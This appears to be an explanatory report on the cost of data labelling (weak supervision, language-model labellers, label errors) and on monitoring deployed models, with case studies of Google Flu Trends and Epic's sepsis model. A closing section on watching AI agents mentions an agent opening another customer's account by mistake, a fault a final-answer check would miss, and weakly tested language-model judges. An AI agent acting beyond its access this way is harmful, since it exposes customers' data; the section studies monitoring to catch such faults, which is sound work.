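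*Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021) describes a more extreme case, the effort that led to ImageNet. Around 2005, Princeton researchers set out to find 100 pictures by hand for each of 1.5 million words, and estimated that it would take practically forever. At 10 seconds a picture, one person would need about 200 years of full-time work.

Labels that need an expert cost more, and much of the work is preparation. Bach and colleagues describe writing instructions that cover many unusual cases, training experts to follow them, and sometimes waiting months for the results. Labels also go out of date. One Google team had a model that detected references to a category of products, and then the company widened the category to include accessories and parts. Examples labelled "not in the category" might now belong in it, so the team had to relabel or discard them all. Even reusing the old positive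 labels slightly lowered the new model's score.

### Letting rules vote

Weak supervision produces training labels from many cheap, imperfect sources instead of by hand. Bailis and colleagues noted that experts often label by rule of thumb, for example marking a document as being about cooking because it repeatedly uses the phrase "preheat the oven". They proposed that experts write down these rules for a computer to apply to large amounts of data. The Stanford group had introduced this method in *Data Programming* (2016) and built it into a system called Snorkel.

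A Snorkel user writes labelling functions, which are short programs that take an example and either return a label or abstain. In one task, each example is a chemical and a disease mentioned in the same sentence of a medical abstract. One function labels the pair as causal if the word "causes" appears between them and the chemical comes first. Other functions look the pair up in a database or return the output of an existing model.

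Snorkel's labelling rules often disagree, so it uses a label model to weight their votes by accuracy. Suppose three rules vote on whether an email is spam. Rule 1 looks at the sender and is right 80% of the time, rule 2 looks at the links and is right 70%, and rule 3 looks at capital letters and is right 60%. Suppose also that half of all emails are spam, each rule is equally accurate on spam and on other emails, and the rules make their mistakes independently.

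Rule 1 votes "spam" and the other two vote "not spam". If the email is spam, rule 1 is right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.096. If it is not spam, rule 1 is wrong and the others are right, which has probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.084. The probability of spam is therefore 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.084), or about 53%. A simple majority vote would have labelled the email "not spam".

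Weighting improves accuracy only slightly here. The label model's best guess always matches rule 1's vote, so it is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a simple majority. The label model is more useful for estimating how far to trust each label. The probability of spam is 93% if all three rules vote "spam", but only 53% if rule 1 alone does. Snorkel passes these probabilities to the model it trains, so doubtful examples count for less. Real rules also abstain on many examples, so using several rules gets more examples labelled.

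The trained model can correctly label cases that the rules miss. One abstract described a patient whose muscle disease, myasthenia gravis, became apparent as weakness after a dose of magnesium. None of the 33 rules produced a label for magnesium and myasthenia gravis in that abstract, but a neural network trained on the labels from other abstracts correctly identified magnesium as the cause of the disease's appearance.

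### Estimating accuracy without true labels

The label model needs the accuracy of each rule, which the user usually doesn't know. It can estimate this from how often the rules agree, without any true labels.

Each vote is +1 for "spam" and −1 for "not spam", and the true answer *y* uses the same values. A vote multiplied by *y* is +1 if the rule is right and −1 if it is wrong. For a rule with accuracy *p*, the average of this product is *a* = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a rule that guesses and 1 for a perfect rule. In the example, *a*₁ = 0.6, *a*₂ = 0.4 and *a*₃ = 0.2.

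Let *E*₁₂ be the average product of the votes of rules 1 and 2, which is the share of emails on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Anyone can count this without knowing which emails are spam. Multiplying both votes by *y* does not change their product, because *y* × *y* = 1. If the two rules make mistakes independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so *E*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂. The same holds for the other pairs, and therefore:

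*E*₁₂ × *E*₁₃ / *E*₂₃ = (*a*₁*a*₂ × *a*₁*a*₃) / (*a*₂*a*₃) = *a*₁²

In the example, rules 1 and 2 agree on 62% of emails, rules 1 and 3 on 56%, and rules 2 and 3 on 54%. This gives *E*₁₂ = 0.24, *E*₁₃ = 0.12 and *E*₂₃ = 0.08. Then *a*₁² = 0.24 × 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36, so *a*₁ = 0.6 and rule 1's accuracy is (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 80%. This assumes that rule 1 is better than guessing, because −0.6 is also a square root of 0.36. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) bases its method on groups of three rules like this. Snorkel instead searches for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable.

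The estimates are poor when the rules are weak and there is little data. With 1,000 emails, *E*₂₃ could easily come out as 0.05 instead of 0.08 by chance, and rule 1's estimated accuracy would then be 88%. This is usually easy to fix by adding more unlabelled examples, which are cheap.

Rules that copy each other cause a worse problem. Suppose rule 2 is right 60% of the time and rule 3 is an exact copy of it. Then *E*₁₂ and *E*₁₃ are both 0.12, and *E*₂₃ is 1. The formula gives rule 1 an accuracy of 56% and the two copies an accuracy of 100%, because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy and the copies always agree. More unlabelled data would not correct this. Ratner and colleagues observed many users writing rules that were variations of each other, so Snorkel also searches for pairs of correlated rules and allows for the correlation.

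Using different kinds of evidence also helps. *SALUS* (2026) uses weak supervision to find wrong reference answers in benchmarks that test whether a model can turn a question into a database query. Its rules check the query's results, its structure and how well it matches the question. On 298 tasks that people had checked, rules of different kinds had an average correlation of 0.081, so they were rarely redundant.

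### Snorkel against hand labelling

Ratner and colleagues tested Snorkel at a two-day workshop for biomedical researchers, all of whom could program. Fifteen people attended and 14 wrote rules. Participants had two and a half hours of the seven-hour first day to write rules for finding married couples in news articles.

To compare the participants' rules with hand labelling, Ratner and colleagues used crowd workers' labels rather than having participants label data themselves. They split these labels into 15 sets of about 2,500, the number one person could produce in seven hours at 10 seconds a label. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100. Models trained on participants' rules averaged 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on hand labels. Eight of the 14 participants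 matched or beat the models trained on hand labels.

The abstract reports that experts built models 2.8 times faster with Snorkel. The figure seems to be seven hours divided by two and a half, which would leave out the time spent teaching people to use Snorkel. That is fair for someone who will use Snorkel many times, but it would overstate the speedup for someone who will use it once.

Both averages are also low compared with 54.2, the score of a model trained on the full set of hand labels and of another trained on 11 rules that Ratner and colleagues wrote themselves. Good rules can therefore replace a large hand-labelled set on this task, but first-time users didn't write rules that good in an afternoon.

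They also tried medical images, for which Bailis and colleagues had said experts would need years. They used eighteen rules to label X-rays based on radiologists' written reports. An image model trained on these labels scored 72.0 at detecting abnormal lungs, compared with 76.2 for one trained on hand labels, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The saving is large, but only because radiologists had already done the expert work of writing the reports. The same approach would not work for a carpet mill with no written inspection records.

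### Snorkel inside Google

DryBell was a version of Snorkel for Google's computing systems. In one test, a developer spent what Bach and colleagues call a short time writing ten rules to detect a topic, and the system used them to label 684,000 examples. A model trained on those labels was as good as one trained on 80,000 hand labels. In the product task, where the category had widened, a model trained using eight rules was as good as one trained on 12,000 hand labels.

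The developers also checked their rules and tuned the models on hand-labelled development sets of 11,000 examples for the topic task and 14,000 for the product task. The method still saved tens of thousands of labels in the topic task, but in the product task the development set was larger than the 12,000 labels that the rules replaced. A model trained directly on that development set scored about 5% lower than the weakly supervised one, so the rules improved the model, but it is doubtful that they saved any labels.

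Much of the benefit came from resources that Google already had. Some rules used its internal language models, web crawlers or Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts. When Bach and colleagues removed every rule that depended on resources too slow or expensive for live use, only simple pattern-matching rules remained. The models then scored 14% lower in the topic task and 37% lower in the product task than models trained directly on the development sets. A company without such resources might do better to train directly on its development set than to use rules.

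### How many clean labels weak supervision needs

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examined the use of clean labels in weak supervision, which trains models on labels produced by rules. Researchers usually choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training by using a validation set, a group of correctly labelled examples kept out of the training data. Zhu and colleagues tested five methods on eight standard text datasets. When they chose the settings with labels from the rules instead of clean ones, the trained models barely beat the rules themselves, and settings picked at random worked just as well as the chosen ones.

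They then trained directly on the clean labels, starting from RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of text. For most of the classification tasks, 10 to 20 clean examples per category were enough to match one of the best weak supervision methods. Sorting film reviews into positive and negative would take 20 to 40 labels, which is a few minutes' work. Weak supervision was better when there were fewer than five clean examples per category. On OntoNotes, a dataset for finding names in text, training directly on clean labels took about 400 sentences to match weak supervision.

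A team can train first on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. With 50 clean examples per category, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Zhu and colleagues also pointed out that writing the rules takes someone who understands the subject and can program, and that labelling a few examples may be cheaper.

In *Stronger Than You Think* (2025), Zhang, Cai and colleagues replied that the standard datasets were too easy. They reproduced the earlier results, then tried harder tasks. Two were sorting questions to a bank into 77 types, using 209 keyword rules, and sorting product reviews into 31 categories. In both, direct training needed more than 1,000 clean labels to catch up. In a third task, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, it was still 5% behind after using all 200 available clean labels.

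These results conflict less than the two titles suggest. With 77 types of question, 1,000 labels is about 13 per type, close to the number that Zhu and colleagues found. A task with many categories needs many labels, and examples of rare categories are hard to find. Zhang and colleagues counted labels rather than hours. At 10 seconds each, 1,000 labels take less than three hours, and writing 209 good rules probably takes longer. Rules are most likely to save money where each label needs a lawyer or a doctor.

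The main alternative to weak supervision is to start with a better model. Snorkel's 2017 user study used a network that learned the task mostly from the labels it was given. A pre-trained model would probably have learned much more from 2,500 hand labels, so the gap between rules and hand labelling might have been smaller. Better models reduced the amount of labelling needed, a saving the Stanford group had expected to come from tools.

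### Language models as labellers

Large language models can label text from written instructions, without training examples. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, giving both the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included deciding whether a text was about content moderation and what position it took. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's. At those prices, 100,000 labels would cost about $300 from ChatGPT and $9,000 from crowd workers.

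Gilardi and colleagues measured ChatGPT's accuracy against the labels of trained research assistants, which they took as correct, and scored only the texts on which two assistants agreed. The assistants agreed on about 79% of texts, so the test left out many of the hardest. Even so, ChatGPT's accuracy on the yes-or-no question of relevance ranged from 83% for tweets by members of Congress down to 59% for a new set of tweets from 2023. It gave the same text the same label 91% to 97% of the time, but this shows only that it was consistent, not that it was accurate. The study used GPT-3.5, which is very old by now, and current models are far better.

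Cost still matters for large datasets. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) found GPT-4o accurate as a labeller but judged it prohibitively expensive compared with rules, which cost almost nothing to run. But at Gilardi's price, labelling DryBell's 684,000 topic examples would cost about $2,000, probably less than the cost of a developer's time to write and test rules. Labelling the 6.5 million product examples would cost nearly $20,000. Longer texts and more expensive models would raise both figures.

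Several groups combine the two approaches. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) uses code-writing models to produce the labelling rules, with promising results compared with rules written by people, though *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* found that some machine-written rules gave wrong labels. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) uses one model to propose passages that might mention a dataset and a stronger language model, instead of voting, to judge each passage in context. People still built the evaluation set.

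### When accurate labels lead to wrong conclusions

A labeller can be accurate overall and still mislead if it makes more mistakes on one group than another. Suppose a carpet mill buys yarn from two suppliers and makes 1,000 rolls from each, and 100 rolls in each batch have faults. A machine labeller catches every fault in the light yarn from one supplier but misses 30 of the 100 faults in the dark yarn from the other. It labels 98.5% of the rolls correctly, but the mill will conclude that the dark yarn is better, because its fault rate appears to be 7%, compared with 10% for the light yarn.

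Yang and Wang (2026) demonstrated this in *Benchmark Illusion* by simulating a drug trial. Three imaginary labellers read 10,000 patient records and marked those that mentioned a bad reaction. Yang and Wang then estimated the drug's effect on the risk of a reaction, whose true value they had set at 1.0.

| Labeller's mistakes | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
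| Mostly misses reactions in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly misses reactions in patients who did not | 93.8% | 1.43 |

In Yang and Wang's constructed example, the least accurate labeller gave the least biased estimate. They had chosen the error patterns to show this, so they also tried real data. They had eight language models score pupils' essays that people had already scored in a trial of reading lessons. Every model's scores showed that the lessons helped, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from the human scores. The model whose scores were closest to the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. In a study of Russian state television, labels from some models reversed the original finding about whether officials got the credit for good news.

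Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from 21 social science datasets. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the human and the machine labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The machine labels led to a different conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These rates give equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one.

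These rates probably overstate the harm from machines alone. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if it crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and errors were most common near that threshold, where small changes in the labels can change the conclusion. A second team of human labellers would also have changed some conclusions, but the study compared the machines only with random baselines. Newer models may also carry less risk, since risk fell as models improved and the newest model tested was GPT-4o or one of similar age. But going from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion cut the risk only from 36.6% to 31.6%.

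More recent work still finds uneven errors in machine labels. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that some models are too lenient, which makes online content look safer than it is, while others lean towards neutral labels, which makes opinion look less polarised. A researcher who switched models halfway through a project could reverse the result. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that machine labels distorted measurements of how online arguments escalate, for instance by making it look as though addressing someone as "you" leads to escalation. The bias appeared on every forum in the study but not in conversations with chatbots.

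Product teams face the same risk when they use machine labels to compare two suppliers or to check whether a new model treats some customers worse. The remedy is a modest number of human labels, chosen to cover the groups the team wants to compare. Baumann and colleagues found that conclusions drawn from 100 human labels had a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% for conclusions drawn from a mix of human and uncorrected machine labels. But such a small sample misses many real differences. Statistical methods that use human labels to correct machine ones also reduced false positives, but increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

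*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that machine labels can also be hard to reproduce because providers change their hosted models. A team that labels only its new data with the changed model could mistake the change in labels for drift in the data.

### Changing the data or changing the model

The survey *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes between improving the data while keeping the model mostly fixed and improving the model on fixed data. Several of the experiments above took one of these two approaches, and the table lists their results.

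| What changed | What stayed fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule votes weighted by estimated accuracy instead of equally (Ratner and colleagues, chemical reactions) | The text model and the rules | F1 rose from 48.6 to 54.1 |
| The same change (Bach and colleagues, topic task) | The classifier and the rules | Score rose from 109.0 to 117.5, where 100 is training on the development set |
| Hand labels increased from 80,000 to 175,000 (Bach and colleagues, topic task) | The classifier | F1 rose by 4.6 points |
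| Llama labeller enlarged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (Baumann and colleagues) | The tasks and instructions | Wrong conclusions fell from 50.3% to 31.6% |

Both kinds of change help, but the sizes of the gains don't show which is the better investment, because the scores are on different scales and the studies don't include the costs. Enlarging a language model is also very expensive for the company that trains it, though cheap for the team that uses it.

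Zhu and colleagues tested the model's contribution more directly. They trained three versions of RoBERTa on the same rule-made labels, each pretrained on a different amount of text, from one million words up to the full amount. The versions pretrained on little text mostly learned to copy the rules' mistakes. The fully pretrained version learned more from the same flawed labels. Early in training, it was more accurate on the true labels than on the rule-made ones, even though it was trained only on the rule-made ones, and it kept this advantage if training stopped in time.

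Wrong labels in a test set make these comparisons harder because they can hide which model is better. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. A program flagged examples whose label disagreed with a model's predictions, and five crowd workers checked each flagged example. For ImageNet, workers checked 5,440 of the 50,000 pictures and found 2,916 wrong labels. The average error rate across the ten sets was at least 3.3%, and could be higher because nobody checked the examples the program did not flag. Northcutt and Athalye worked at Cleanlab, which makes software for finding label errors, but they published the errors for anyone to inspect.

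About 6% of the ImageNet labels were wrong, so a model that got every picture right would have scored only about 94%. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models. But on the mislabelled pictures alone, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often, because they had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the share of mislabelled pictures rose by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on correct labels. Many companies' own data are messier than ImageNet, so a team that relied on its uncorrected test set could pay for a larger model that was worse.

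## Tests of monitoring after deployment

Some teams find out late, or not at all, whether a model's predictions were correct, so they have to watch for indirect signs of trouble. Researchers have tested some of these signs in experiments but have rarely tested monitoring tools in live products.

### Broken data, changed inputs and changed answers

Broken data is the easiest problem to catch. At a carpet mill, a camera may start sending black pictures, or a program may start recording loom speed in different units. Fixed rules catch many of these faults, for instance by rejecting any speed above the loom's maximum.

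Drift is harder to detect, because the data are still valid but the world has changed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In data drift, the inputs move away from the training data, as when the mill starts making darker carpets. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes, as when customers start returning carpets with slight colour variations that they used to accept. The pictures look the same as before, but some rolls that used to count as sound are now faulty.

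A program can detect data drift by comparing new inputs with old ones. This does not work for concept drift if the inputs stay the same, because only correct labels for new inputs will reveal it. Data drift may also be harmless. For example, a detector that looks for broken threads might work just as well on dark carpet as on light carpet.

### Why the right answers are missing

A bank has to wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay a loan, and it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Teams in this position monitor substitutes for the outcome, such as the distribution of the inputs, the share of cases the model puts in each category, or the number of complaints.

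People sometimes act on a prediction in ways that change the outcome. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe this problem in hospitals, where doctors treat a patient because a model has predicted a complication. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, of whom 100 would develop the complication without treatment. Doctors treat all 200 and prevent 60 of the 100 cases. The records then show that only 40 of the 200 flagged patients became ill, so the model's flags appear to be right 20% of the time, when 50% would have been right without treatment. More effective treatment makes the model look worse, and a new model trained on these records would underestimate the risk to such patients.

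Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, make the same point and add that patients, treatments and ways of measuring change over time. Although a factory can check some unflagged parts at random, a hospital can't withhold treatment from flagged patients at random just to measure its model.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Engineers who run deployed systems reported in interviews that substitutes produce many false alarms. A statistical test at the usual 5% level raises an alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. A team that runs 100 independent tests every day therefore gets five false alarms a day on average, and only about 0.6% of days pass without one. If the team has one real problem a month, it gets about 150 false alarms in the same period.

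Real checks are not independent, because many inputs change together. The average is still five alarms a day, but there are more quiet days and some days with dozens.

The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each check then raises a false alarm only 0.05% of the time, and about 95% of days have no false alarms. But each check also needs a much bigger change to trigger an alarm, so the team finds real problems later or misses them.

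Collecting more data helps tests catch small changes, but it also makes them respond to changes that don't matter. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare two sets of readings, measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If a mill's humidity readings have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average has to move by about 5 points to trigger the test at the 5% level with 100 old and 100 new readings. With a million of each, a move of about 0.05 points is enough, though a change that small is unlikely to harm any model.

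People who receive too many useless alarms stop reading them, which engineers call alert fatigue. They can then miss an alarm that matters because it looks the same as the others.

### An experiment on detecting changed inputs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested how quickly different methods detect data drift. They took pictures of handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and altered some of the data by adding noise, rotating or enlarging pictures, removing examples of one category, or making subtle changes designed to fool a classifier. Each detector then had to determine from a sample of unlabelled pictures whether the data had changed.

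The best detector used the classifier that was already classifying the pictures, which gives each picture a probability for each of ten categories. The detector ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each category's probabilities, comparing old and new pictures, and applied the Bonferroni correction. The table shows how often it detected a change.

| Pictures examined | All changes | Small changes | Medium changes | Large changes |
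|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 54% | 76% | 100% |

The detector costs almost nothing to add to an existing classifier and is useful for catching sudden, large changes, but it is less useful for small ones. A mill that takes 100 pictures a day would need more than three months to collect 10,000, and even then the detector would miss nearly half of the small changes.

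The detectors also flagged harmless changes. In one test, the old pictures showed objects from one side and the new pictures showed them from the other. The detectors detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. The detectors even found a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which was also harmless.

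Rabanser and colleagues needed correct labels to tell harmful changes in the data from harmless ones. They trained a second classifier to distinguish new pictures from old, took the pictures it was most confident were new, and checked the original model's answers on those. This worked with labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the pictures in the sample. A tool can therefore greatly reduce the amount of labelling, but people still have to label some pictures.

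Detectors would probably do worse on a real production line. The experiment compared fixed batches of pictures, but live data arrive in a stream where neighbouring readings are similar. Rabanser and colleagues left that case to future work. All the detectors also compared only inputs, so they would not detect a change in what customers regard as a fault.

### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how a model's error changes over time if nobody retrains it. They tested four common types of model on each of 32 datasets, which covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at hospital clinics, delays at US airports and share prices. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data up to a random date and tested it on data from a later date. They then divided the model's later error by its error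 at the time of training.

Models got worse with age in 91% of the combinations. Some declined slowly, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its errors grew quickly, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew, which would be easy to miss on a dashboard showing only average error.

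Vela and colleagues did not say how much worse a model had to become to count towards the 91%. They chose datasets without abrupt changes, which makes the result more striking. But all four types of model were fairly small, and some of the decline may come from a poor match between model and task. For example, a random forest can't predict a value outside the range it saw in training, so one trained on last year's share prices will fail if the price doubles.

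The expected error of a fixed model changes only if the inputs or their link to the right answers change, so Vela and colleagues went too far in concluding that model ageing is separate from data drift. The results are better read as showing that changes too small to notice on a chart can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. This still undermines the use of input drift as a signal for retraining, since the same drift was harmless to some models and serious for others.

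If the choice of model determines how fast it ages, better modelling reduces the monitoring and retraining a product needs. This also matters for the Stanford group's argument that costs are high because tools are missing. Vela and colleagues thought the solution was to make models more stable. Automatic retraining can make a model worse, for instance by causing it to lose older patterns, so many high-risk industries avoid it.

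Some models degrade slowly. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a model that scores patients' risk across the US Veterans Health Administration. It found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019, and treated the pandemic years as a separate period of sudden drift. According to the study, hospitals with more varied patients or faster-changing practices may have greater gradual drift.

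### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of a deployed model going wrong, and its error was easy to notice. From 2008, the service used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like symptoms. Its estimates were almost immediate, while the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took about two weeks to appear. In early 2013, Google's estimate was more than twice the figure the CDC later reported.

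David Lazer and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2014, found that Google Flu Trends' estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They blamed the original model and later changes to Google's search engine. Google had picked 45 search terms out of 50 million candidates to fit 1,152 data points, so some terms probably matched by chance. It also kept changing the search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which changed what people typed. Bailis and colleagues attributed the failure to drift, which accounts for the search engine changes but not the weakness in the original model.

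The CDC published its figures every week, so a simple chart of the model's errors would have shown the problem long before 2013. Lazer and colleagues also found that projecting forward from three-week-old CDC figures was more accurate than Google's model. Deciding what to do about the errors was harder, and better software for detecting drift would not have helped much with that. Google later added CDC data to the model and stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

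### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the software that many US hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

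The area under the curve is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63, far below the company's own figures. At the alert threshold examined, it flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists scores at other hospitals from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

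The 2021 test does not show that the model had drifted, and the model may never have worked well in Michigan. Epic and the researchers disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis, and a monitoring tool could not have settled that question. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. That is true, but the model was already missing 67% of cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more.

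Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new version uses a more flexible type of model, learns from each hospital's own data, and predicts a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

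The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, up from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When each version's threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the share of flagged patients who developed sepsis rose from 7–14% to 13–26%. This roughly halved false alarms without any change to the monitoring software. Because Epic introduced the better algorithm, the new definition and the local data at once, the study can't separate their contributions to the gain.

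Staff still faced a lot of alerts. The model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, and a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but didn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

Even these results may overstate the new version's performance. The study's definition of sepsis required a doctor to order antibiotics and a test for infection, so an alert that prompted those orders could help a patient meet the definition. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. The study also left out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the definition in their first hour without a blood count, before the model could give a reliable score.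 It did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version of Epic's tool. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, almost three years after its replacement came out. Epic's other tools also have a mixed record. TechTarget reported on a review of 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, in which no tool had an average score above 0.79.

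### How often anyone tests the monitoring tools

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed the literature on monitoring live systems. Their searches returned 7,186 items. After screening these and following up citations, they kept 37 academic publications and 57 items of "gray literature", such as preprints and companies' websites. Of these 94 items, 16 described engineers' practices and problems. The other 78 each presented a monitoring method or tool, and the table shows how its makers tested it.

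| Evidence that the method or tool works | Sources | Share of 78 |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 | 58% |
| Test offline or under controlled conditions | 24 | 31% |
| Test in a live product | 9 | 12% |

Most of the 45 untested entries were product websites. A company may well have tested its product privately, so the figure doesn't mean that 58% of the tools fail. But buyers have little evidence for judging them. One vendor reports monitoring more than 10 billion model outputs, which shows that people use the product but not how many problems it catches or how many false alarms it raises. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 46 of the 50 sources were gray literature.

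Naveed and colleagues did not grade the quality of their sources, and they took only the first 200 results from Google, which probably favoured companies with good marketing. They also left out methods with no sign of real-world use, so the 24 offline tests understate how much laboratory research exists. These choices explain the small number of live tests less easily, because the review was about live systems.

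The review divides monitoring into six stages: deciding what to watch, collecting the data, detecting problems, notifying people, analysing the cause and responding. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, but people still do most of the work of choosing what to measure and finding out what went wrong. Most automatic responses either block unacceptable output or retrain the model, and both follow fixed rules whatever the cause.

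Naveed and colleagues also counted how many sources reported each problem and how many offered something that dealt with at least part of it.

| Problem | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |
| Right answers that arrive late or never | 15 | 8 |
| Trade-offs, such as missed faults against false alarms | 19 | 9 |
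| Unclear responsibilities and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |

Researchers and vendors have concentrated on detecting drift, which relatively few sources list as a problem. The most commonly reported problem, in 31 sources, was finding which component caused a fault, and only a few sources offered any help with it. These counts of mentions don't show how many hours each problem takes. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift, probably because detecting it requires knowing the correct answers.

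### Watching agents

Monitoring an AI agent means watching every step it takes as well as its final answer. Naveed and colleagues list faults that a good final answer can hide, including needless repetition, invalid requests to a tool and unsafe actions. For example, an agent that handles refunds might pay the right amount after opening another customer's account by mistake. A monitor that checks only the refund amount would miss this error.

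Engineers record a trace, a log of each step that shows which tool the agent called, with what input, and what came back. Because people can read only a small share of these traces, many products use a second language model to judge them. Naveed and colleagues consider these judges weakly tested, especially on how closely they agree with experts and whether they stay reliable as conditions change. The sources on how well agents carry out their tasks were all gray literature.

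Checking every step multiplies the false alarms. If an agent takes 20 steps and a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, about 18% of faultless tasks will raise an alarm, since 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. At 1,000 such tasks a day, people would have to review about 180 falsely flagged tasks, in addition to any final answers they already check. A more accurate judge or a more capable agent that needed fewer steps would reduce this number, and both would be improvements in models.

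### What better tools could take over

Some of the remaining work exists because tools are missing. When a fault detector suddenly rejects too many rolls, the cause may be the camera, the program that prepares the pictures, the model or the server, and an engineer may have to search the logs of each. Naveed and colleagues sort a system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the outputs, and none of their 94 sources covered monitoring of all five. They propose giving each request an identifier that stays with it through every layer, so that software can rank the likely sources of a fault. Engineers could test such a tool by introducing faults on purpose and timing how long people take to find them. The Stanford group had this sort of tool in mind, and it could save many hours.

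Language models could also do some of the investigating, by reading logs and past incident reports and suggesting a cause. Naveed and colleagues recommend research on this, with people approving each repair until the system has proved reliable. Models have become much better at this work, so the share of investigation that needs an engineer may fall quickly, with the saving coming from better models as well as better tools.

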